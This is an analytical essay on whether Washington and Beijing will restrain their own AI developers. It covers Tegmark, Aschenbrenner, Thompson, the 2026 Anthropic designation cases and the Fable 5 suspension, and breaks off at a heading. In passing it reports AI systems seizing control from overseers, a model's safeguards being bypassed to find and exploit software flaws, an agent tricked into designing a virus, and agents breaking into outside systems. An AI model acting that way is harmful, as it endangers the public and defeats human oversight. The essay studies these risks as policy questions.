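# Whether the United States and China share an interest in keeping advanced AI under government control, and what that means for AI safety cooperation

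## The argument that states will restrain AI companies to protect their own power

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in both the United States and China. These frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Both governments buy from the companies and regulate them, but the companies train the models and decide what to build next.

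Some writers expect the US and Chinese governments to tighten their control over AI companies out of self-interest. People who run a powerful state want to stay in power, and an AI system capable enough to rival the state would threaten that. Washington and Beijing should therefore each want to restrain their own developers. If that is right, the two governments share an interest even while they compete, and an agreement on AI safety would be easier to reach than their rivalry suggests.

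Governments can control AI at three levels. Under *oversight*, a company must test its systems and report the results, but otherwise runs its own affairs. Under *command*, the government can order the company to block, change or hand over a system. Under *ownership*, the state holds the company or the project outright. A government can have any of these levels of control without slowing AI development. It could, for example, take over a laboratory and double its budget. The optimistic argument depends on *restraint*, which means that a government limits or slows what its own developers build or release.

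Governments also face several different threats from AI. A company at home might grow strong enough to defy the state. An AI system might act against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they might be unable to reliably stop or correct it, which researchers call loss of control. A terrorist organisation, a criminal gang or an individual might use AI for an attack. A rival state might get ahead in AI.

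These fears call for different policies. A government that fears one of its own companies can take the company over and continue development without slowing down. A takeover does not address the danger of a machine that its makers cannot stop, whether they work for a firm or a ministry. The obvious remedy for that danger is to delay building the machine. Fear of terrorists is a reason to keep a system away from the public, which a government can do while it builds stronger ones in secret. Fear of a rival state is usually a reason to hurry. So only the fear of an uncontrollable machine leads directly to restraint on development, and much of the disagreement described below arises because writers differ on which fear will influence governments most.

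### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument has seven steps.

1. Advanced AI will confer power that rivals a state's, either on the people who control it or on the AI system itself.
2. The people who govern a state want to keep their power.
3. They will see the threat in time to do something about it.
4. They have the means to act against developers: laws, contracts, money and, in the last resort, force.
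5. They will use those means to restrain developers, and will not simply take them over and speed them up.
6. Each government gains when the other restrains its developers too.
7. Agreement between the two governments therefore becomes easier.

Step 2 is the only claim about motive. Steps 1, 3 and 4 are about ability, first the technology's and then governments'. The last three steps are about strategy, meaning what a government with this motive and these abilities will choose to do and how its choice affects the other government's.

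The claim about motive is the easiest to grant, and it is tempting to let it carry the rest. It cannot. Rulers have wanted to keep power for as long as there have been rulers, and the same wish has led them to disarm, to arm, to ban inventions and to pour money into them. The steps also have to hold together. If each of the first six had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all six would be true only about 26 per cent of the time. (The two governments might still reach an agreement for some other reason, such as trade or a bad accident.)

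The officials who want to protect the state's power may no longer be in office when AI threatens it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, remarks in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* (2026) that an American president tries to push through every goal quickly because only the current term is guaranteed. For such a president, a threat to the state ten years away is largely a successor's problem. A ruling party that expects to govern indefinitely has more reason to look ahead, so on this point the argument may fit China better than the United States.

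### Musk and Tegmark on a machine that unseats governments

The best-known version of the argument goes back to a trip to China by Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and launched the AI company xAI later in 2023. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) reports that before leaving on 1 June 2023, he met the ministers in charge of commerce and technology and the party secretary of Shanghai. Reuters reported that he also met Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the party's sixth-highest official, though neither Musk nor the government announced the meeting.

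After the talks, Musk said he had told his hosts that an overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields) developed in China would be a risk to "the sovereignty of the Chinese government". He thought they took the point to heart (AFP, *Musk Says China Detailed Plans to Regulate AI*, 2023). In July he repeated the story in a live Twitter discussion with two members of Congress. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," he said, and he believed Beijing would be open to an international framework for regulating AI (NBC San Diego, *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*). Dylan Butts's report on the discussion in the South China Morning Post quoted him as counting China on "team humanity".

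This is thin evidence about Chinese thinking. It is one man's impression of private meetings, and Musk conceded that he had "some vested interest in China", where Tesla has a large factory. One of the two members of Congress, Mike Gallagher, did not accept the inference. Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said he feared that even if the party's leaders took the warning seriously, it would not be enough to slow their AI work, and that Xi Jinping would use the technology to cement "totalitarian control". Musk's conduct is another reason for caution. He said that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he had founded xAI, which he launched that same day.

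Max Tegmark, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has attributed more influence to Musk's remark than Musk did. Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that called in 2023 for a pause in advanced AI development. He told CNBC in late 2024 that the remark had drawn a very strong reaction, that some of the officials had never thought about the matter, and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. The chronology does not support his suggestion that the remark led to the regulations. Tegmark placed the meeting in "early 2023", but the trip ended in June. AFP also reported that Musk came home saying the Chinese had told him about their plans to regulate AI, and it described the measures as almost certain to become law. Beijing was therefore already preparing its rules before it could have acted on his warning. China's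 foreign ministry was not immediately available to comment on the anecdote, and the CNBC article contains no reply from Musk.

Tegmark's argument does not depend on the anecdote. He set it out in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), an essay against what he calls the entente strategy, which he attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the RAND Corporation. Under this strategy, democracies would scale up AI quickly, deny China the chips it needs and negotiate from a position of strength. Tegmark defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. He thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He therefore calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one builds AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off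 than the loser.

Tegmark wants governments to regulate AI as they do medicines and aircraft, for which countries set safety standards to protect their own citizens. Governments would allow every AI tool that met the national standard. A developer of AGI would have to supply a numerical safety guarantee, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. For a reactor, by Tegmark's figures, the chance of a meltdown must be below 0.0001 per cent a year. No one can supply such a guarantee for AGI, so developers would have to wait until they could. He would apply the rule to development as well as sale, as governments do for biological work that could start a pandemic.

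No treaty is necessary at this stage. Tegmark told CNBC that the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, because it wants to stay in control. He made a similar point in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* (Pascale Davies, Euronews, November 2024), saying that each country would adopt standards for its own purposes, not to appease the other. Once both powers have rules at home, they gain from cooperating to harmonise them. They also start to worry that North Korea or some other country will build what they have forbidden, so they press the rest of the world to join.

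That sequence leaves little for a US-China agreement to do. If each government would hold back whatever the other did, neither needs a promise from the other, and an agreement would mostly cover how to handle third countries together. An agreement matters far more if each would hold back only when sure that the other would too. Tegmark presents the sequence partly as a forecast and partly as advice. The essay calls it a strategy he advocates, and he described it to CNBC as his "optimistic path forward", so it would be unfair to count every month without such standards as a failed prediction.

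The argument depends on whether the people in charge believe that they would lose control to AI. Tegmark observes that supporters of the entente strategy agree with him that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that it will not happen to them. A government that shares their confidence sees an arms race with a very large prize rather than a suicide race, so its wish to keep power gives it a reason to race. The standards for medicines are a weaker precedent for the same reason. A regulator gives up very little national power by refusing a dangerous drug, while a government may think that it would give up a great deal by forgoing AGI.

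In the same CNBC article, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China doubted that the argument applies to China. "I would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities" out of fear for party rule, she said, adding that similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while building a regulatory apparatus to limit what AGI may do inside the country. China would then control the use of AGI tightly but do very little to restrain its development. The internet is a good comparison because the party feared it but kept expanding it under censorship. The comparison may not hold, however, for a system that might not obey its censors. Schaefer did not rule out cooperation, and pointed to Chinese policymakers who favour an international body under the United Nations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

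A government can fear losing control of AI and still decide to race. South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* assumes that AI endangers the party, and recalls a chatbot that answered a question about the Chinese dream with a wish to live in America. It concludes that Beijing must compete to win, even at the risk of creating something it cannot control, because other countries are in the same race. Official language also combines ambition with concern about control. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports a January 2026 speech in which Xi ranked AI with the steam engine and electricity and told officials that it must not "spiral out of control". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the balance has shifted since 2017, with Beijing loosening and tightening its control over AI policy in cycles, depending on its technological confidence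 and the state of the economy.

### Aschenbrenner, Thompson and Smith on companies as rivals of the state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also thinks that governments will not leave superintelligence to private companies, but he expects governments to build it. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecasts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He stresses that this is a prediction, not a recommendation. He expects officials to conclude that superintelligence is the country's most important defence project and that they cannot leave it to a start-up, which he compares to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

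Aschenbrenner's chapter raises all four fears. A chief executive who alone controlled superintelligence could stage a coup against the US government. Badly supervised systems could try to seize control from their human overseers. Terrorist groups and countries such as North Korea could use the technology to hold the world hostage. China could steal the finished models, and Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories may be what finally prompts the government to start the project. He expects the companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government rather than be literally nationalised. The government would mainly command the companies, though it would also have a good deal of ownership, and their relationship with the Pentagon would resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

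The person in charge of the project would have "to build AGI, and to build it fast". The plan leaves only a little room for slowing down. Aschenbrenner allows that the country may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, and he imagines officials considering a three-month delay to a training run just as they receive an intelligence report that China has stolen the models and is racing ahead. Abroad, he wants a coalition of democracies to win the race and then enforce a ban on proliferation. Other countries would get a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. The coalition would make this offer as the winner, which is very different from two equal powers agreeing to hold back.

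Still, Aschenbrenner's scenario contains one argument for the optimists. Competing companies find it hard to slow down together, since any of them may defect and take the market. A single project under one chain of command could stop on an order. A government takeover might therefore make restraint more feasible even while making it less likely, because a government that changed its mind about the danger could slow or stop the project. Aschenbrenner considers the project inevitable, but he is unsure how well officials would handle such decisions and leaves open whether the project will be any good.

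More than one person has proposed combining government control of AI with rapid development. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a government AI programme, notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". In the original Manhattan Project, the American government gained complete control over a new weapon by building it as quickly as it could.

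Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, reached a similar view from a dispute already under way. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the military use of its models, the Pentagon moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published that March, explains the severity of this response in terms of power. Thompson argues that international law has force only where somebody can enforce it, and that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison seriously. To the extent that AI is as important as nuclear weapons, he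 reasons, a company that builds it and sets conditions on its use is creating a power base that could rival the US military. In his view, the government will destroy such a company or remove its leader unless it accepts a subservient position, because no state will tolerate an "independent power structure" that seeks to escape its control.

Thompson's critics sometimes overlook that his two options are conditional. He says current models are obviously not that powerful, and that the options apply if models are on their way to becoming so. He also says he does not want Anthropic destroyed. By June his view of the company had hardened. Reece (2026) quotes a later article in which he says Anthropic's leadership effectively wants "power over everything and everyone".

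This account gives no reason to expect slower development. Thompson wants the United States to move towards autonomous weapons because its adversaries will, and he thinks more AI is safer than less because the best defence against AI will be other AI. In the dispute, the company was defending limits on its own system and the government was trying to remove them. An official who wants to keep power can be content with fast development as long as the developer follows the government's orders.

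Thompson and Aschenbrenner disagree about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. Thompson favours them because a world of closed systems would give unimaginable power to the systems' owners. Aschenbrenner opposes them at the frontier because they would hand American superintelligence to China and to every terrorist group. Each argument is sound given the danger it addresses, since publishing the parameters breaks up the companies' power but also spreads dangerous abilities to small groups. A government that fears both dangers therefore cannot decide whether to allow open-weight models just by asking what would preserve its own power.

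In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion, March 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith extends Thompson's point about the United States to all states. He bases his argument on the state's monopoly on force, an idea from the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defined the state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. Smith reasons that a state which a private militia could defeat can no longer make laws or keep the public safe. American law lets citizens own guns, but not working tank cannon or nuclear bombs. Smith argues that a company that alone controlled an obedient superintelligence would be far stronger than any militia, and that its chief executive would be "Emperor of Earth" whether or not he took the title. The Chinese Communist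 Party, the European Union and Vladimir Putin would be as subordinate to him as Washington. Smith concludes that any state, democratic or not, will try to seize control of frontier AI in some way once the technology seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

Of these versions, Smith's gives the best reason to think that Washington and Beijing share an interest, because it applies to any form of government. But it stretches Weber's definition of the state, which depends on legitimacy. Under that definition, a state can leave a great deal of force in private hands as long as it decides who may use it and when. The state's monopoly is therefore compatible with a large private arms industry and rapid technical progress within it. Aschenbrenner mentions in a footnote that American companies help develop parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. The government insists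 on custody of the weapons but has never required the arsenal to be small.

The second half of Smith's essay discusses a different danger, one that does support limits on what companies release. He imagines a teenager who tricks an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) into designing a lethal virus and having a laboratory post him a sample. Smith asks why governments ban tanks but leave such agents unregulated. He answers that agents are economically valuable, as cars are, and that nobody has yet used one for a massacre. He expects governments to recognize the danger only after an attack, as they did with airliners after September 2001. Smith is sure that rulers will act once they see the threat, but this prediction is a serious problem for the claim that they will see it in time.

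### The replies to Thompson

Thompson's essay provoked an argument within days, much of it about whether he was predicting state coercion or defending it. John Gruber, of the technology blog Daring Fireball, reported that the journalist Nilay Patel had read the crucial passage as a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber (2026) read it as a case against rule by corporations, and asked where Congress was. His question matters for any theory about what "the state" wants, because a president, a defence secretary and a legislature have separate powers to protect, and a company that gives in to one of them may strengthen it at the expense of the others.

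Ball's *Clawed* appeared at about the same time as Thompson's essay and reads more as a rival account than a direct reply. Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, agrees with the administration that it does not sound right for a private firm to set military policy, and he thinks the Pentagon should probably never have accepted the contract's terms. But both the Biden and Trump administrations had accepted them, and a government that changes its mind has ordinary remedies. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract, advised its other suppliers not to accept such terms from subcontractors, or written a new procurement clause. Ball argues that by threatening the company's existence, it instead told every firm in the country to accept the government's terms or go out of business, which he considers an attack on private property. In an interview published by the Hoover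 Institution (2026), he added that if officials were punishing the company for its politics, as their remarks about its liberalism suggested, they were also restricting free speech.

Ball is mainly describing what a government is permitted to do, and Thompson is mainly predicting what it will do, so they can both be right. But the law also affects what a government will do, because it helps determine the means available. Thompson acknowledges that the defence secretary's first declaration, which barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, seemed to exceed his legal authority. When courts enforce such limits, an American president has fewer ways to restrain a developer, even when restraint would be wise.

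Apart from any legal limits, heavy-handed control can also hurt AI companies commercially. Ball expects investors to demand higher returns from companies that the government might ruin, and foreign customers to look for alternatives. He said in an interview that big Chinese technology companies have trouble selling abroad partly because everyone knows their government regards them as military assets. A government that wants its AI companies to be strong as well as obedient has to weigh these effects, which could lead it to settle for overseeing them even if its fears alone would lead it to command or own them.

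Ball ends by warning against treating "democratic" control of AI as the same thing as government control. Thompson would answer that, unlike Amodei, an elected government is at least accountable. The distinction complicates the optimistic argument, because the interest that Washington and Beijing supposedly share belongs to the people who govern, and citizens may want protection from those people. Mass domestic surveillance, one of the two uses that Anthropic refused, would greatly help rulers stay in power.

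Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who had called for more government oversight of AI for years, responded to Thompson in a late March recording. He said Thompson moves from describing how powerful actors behave to telling people to accept it. Wiblin also argued that if the US government really believed AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, it would address the whole industry by making rules against careless development and leaks to China, proposing legislation, and trying to keep AI researchers on its side. He saw none of this. Instead, he saw the government punish one company, Anthropic, for rejecting contract terms, while accepting from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

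The test substantially weakens the idea that fear of private power explains the episode. It weakens Thompson's narrower claim less, because that claim concerned companies that openly assert their independence, and a state might well act first against the one that refused an order. But on that reading, the government was punishing defiance regardless of how capable the system was, so companies can avoid punishment by obeying, without slowing down.

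Wiblin also answered a taunt from the investor Marc Andreessen, who had written that everyone once in favour of government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin replied that nobody sensible wants "more" or "less" control in the abstract. Someone can support mandatory safety tests and still object to an order to permit domestic surveillance. Only the tests concern restraint, since they are a form of oversight and the surveillance order is a command.

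States may not stay powerful enough to restrain AI companies. The blogger sergey, in *Questioning Power*, expects power to pass from governments to companies as technical change speeds up, because democracies take years to respond to anything and an ageing autocrat needs to make only one wrong bet on technology to fall behind. Sergey concedes that the 2026 contest between the US government and Anthropic was hopelessly unequal, since the government could do without the company's models and could also paralyse it for years, whatever a court said later. But sergey argues that AI companies will never again be as weak relative to governments as they are now. Smith expects governments to wait for a catastrophe before acting, and if sergey is right, the companies will be harder to restrain by the time the threat is obvious. The optimistic argument therefore needs a period in which governments are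 already alarmed and still able to act, and none of these writers shows how long that period will last.

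## How the United States government has used its power over AI companies

The US government took its fullest control of any technology in 1946, through the Atomic Energy Act. The Act created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made it the owner of all fissionable material in the country and almost every plant able to produce it. Companies could work for the commission as contractors, but they could not patent weapons. The Act also made nearly all knowledge of bombs and reactors secret from the moment it existed, whoever had discovered it. Anyone who passed on that knowledge intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

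The US government had full control over the country's nuclear weapons, and it built them faster. By its own declassified count, the American arsenal grew from nine weapons in 1946 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Secrecy preserved the American monopoly only until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. In 1954, Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act to let private companies build and run nuclear power reactors.

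AI would be harder to nationalise than nuclear technology was in 1946. The government already owned the bomb factories then, because it had paid for them during the war, and no company had a civilian nuclear product to lose. Private investors have paid for most of frontier AI, and the developers sell it to businesses, households and government agencies. There are also many developers, several of them in China. Plutonium is scarce and hard to make, but anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it.

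Congress could still pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Without one, an administration that wants to control an AI developer has to use statutes written for other purposes. In 2026 the Trump administration tried government purchasing laws and then export laws, both against Anthropic.

### The supply-chain designation

The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier before the dispute that Thompson read as a contest between the state and a private rival. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200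 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon did not regard those limits as a security risk.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance laws predated the kinds of surveillance AI had made possible. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

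On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable". He then gave them until five o'clock on 27 February to accept the clause. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president require companies to prioritise national defence, and make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Forcing the company to supply Claude because national defence needed it would be inconsistent with designating it a supply-chain risk.

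Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

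The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Before doing so, the secretary must consult procurement officials, state in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. The second, section 4713 of title 41, deals with supply-chain risks in federal purchasing and is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

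Lin ruled for Anthropic on section 3252 on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising the government. They had also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by giving it no chance to respond before they acted. She found that Hegseth had gone beyond the statute, which does not let him forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with a supplier. She also held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious, a ground on which American courts strike down agency decisions that lack a reasoned basis. Anthropic lost only on lesser points, including a claim about the separation of powers.

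Michael set out the government's entire rationale in four pages, which he completed after two of the three disputed actions. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. In court the government largely dropped this argument and relied instead on "trust", citing the company's hostility in the press. Lin did not think the officials genuinely feared sabotage. They had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, had kept negotiating with it after the ban, and by April were discussing how to use its new Mythos model, which is especially good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

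But the government won the second case. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". He found no retaliation because, in his view, the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy. He also found that prompt notice and an opportunity to contest the decision satisfied due process. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the court also held that the Act does not require hostile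 intent, so a supplier can be a risk merely because it might limit a function that the government considers necessary.

The two rulings are compatible because they rest on different statutes, but the judges also read the facts differently. Lin treated the two limits as contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas pointed to occasions when Claude had refused tasks that government users requested. Government lawyers in the California case had repeatedly cited one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security work, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory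 supply updates. Those facts are weak evidence that Claude would fail in a particular operation, and they apply to every AI supplier, since whoever trains a model influences what it will refuse to do.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had passed the Act to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She also argued that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security. If she is right about that effect, the ruling gives developers that hope to sell to the Pentagon a reason to train fewer refusals into their models.

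Supporters of the designation defend it on democratic grounds. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a reason to cancel the contract, but not to make other military contractors stop using Claude for unrelated work, such as a catering firm's accounts. Ball said the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract, and Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

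On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force, so defence contractors must keep Anthropic's products out of the work it covers.

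The government's power over Anthropic therefore turned out to be real but limited. Judges were slow to interfere while the country was at war. In April the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the designation, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI in an active conflict. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting the company from former judges, retired officers, civil-liberties groups, technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had warned the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In November it nevertheless held the biggest initial public offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. So far the company has neither submitted nor been destroyed, the two outcomes Thompson described.

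The Pentagon never asked Anthropic to train a weaker model, test more carefully or delay a release, so the dispute is not evidence for the optimists' view about restraint in AI development.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June the administration did something closer to what the optimists expect, though it began with a voluntary measure. On 2 June Trump issued an executive order that gave developers a way to show new models to the government before release, but did not require them to seek approval (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block*). On 10 June Amodei called the order an incremental step and asked for mandatory testing and a legal power to block or reverse the release of models that fail it, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (essay summarised in Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous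 AI models*). His company, Anthropic, had released Claude Fable 5 to the public the day before.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 has safeguards that make it suitable for general use, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and had gone only to selected users. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

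The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, in which it informs one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Export controls usually take the form of published rules that apply to everyone. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models within the country. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when both parties are in California, so the directive also applied inside Anthropic's own offices.

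Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both were open to challenge. A January 2025 rule applied to a model's trained parameters, but the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it, and the department had never before tried to control a model as such. The department had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies still rely on, that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which implies that the law did not already cover it. Mayer Brown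 accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world on that basis.

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were anxious about how far the government might go. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026).

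The letter gave little detail about the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the problem narrow. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and have the model find previously unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. *Suspending Fable 5 access*, a news account that draws partly on Axios's reporting, reports that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release before it issued the order.

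The government relented in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it could now redeploy the model to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable for four more days. This order is easier to explain if the aim was to control who used the model than if it was to keep a dangerous model out of use. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the partial return as a thaw in a standoff that had lasted four months.

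Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to the German broadcaster DW, he wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. He based the decision on his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, according to the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that users had both models back on 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce".

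After 18 days, Anthropic had its product back, and the administration had the cooperation it had only invited in its executive order. On 26 June a second developer announced that it had previewed its next models for the government. It said that, at the government's request, it would release them first to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It called this a "short-term step" towards a repeatable process for future releases. The arrangement was legally voluntary, but two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a company that went ahead without its agreement.

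The episode supports the optimists' claim that governments have the means to act. One letter, with no vote in Congress or prior court hearing, cut off users worldwide from a leading model on the day the letter arrived. The episode is weaker evidence that governments will use those means for restraint. The government did limit what a developer could release, which is restraint by the definition used here, but only for 18 days and partly by accident, since Lutnick had asked Anthropic to exclude foreigners and not to shut down. The order did not stop anyone from training a more powerful model, although Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to its newest systems for two weeks.

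### Voluntary promises, an inquiry and public money

The administration's measures in the autumn were milder, even though AI agents had broken into outside systems over the summer. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it but pointed out that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

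The next day a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The commission enforces consumer-protection and competition law. It can demand documents and sue companies, but it cannot license models before release, so its influence on what developers build next is indirect. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The appointment does not by itself give Clayton legal authority over the developers. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House is at least as concerned about spies and rivals as about accidents.

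The administration has come closest to ownership with chipmakers. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 per cent in the company, paid for with grants it had already awarded. The stake came without a board seat. The same month Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. These deals gave the government a direct financial interest in the industry's growth. If it bought shares in a frontier developer, it would gain some influence over the company, but it would also lose money whenever it held back a profitable model.

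### Which measures count as restraint

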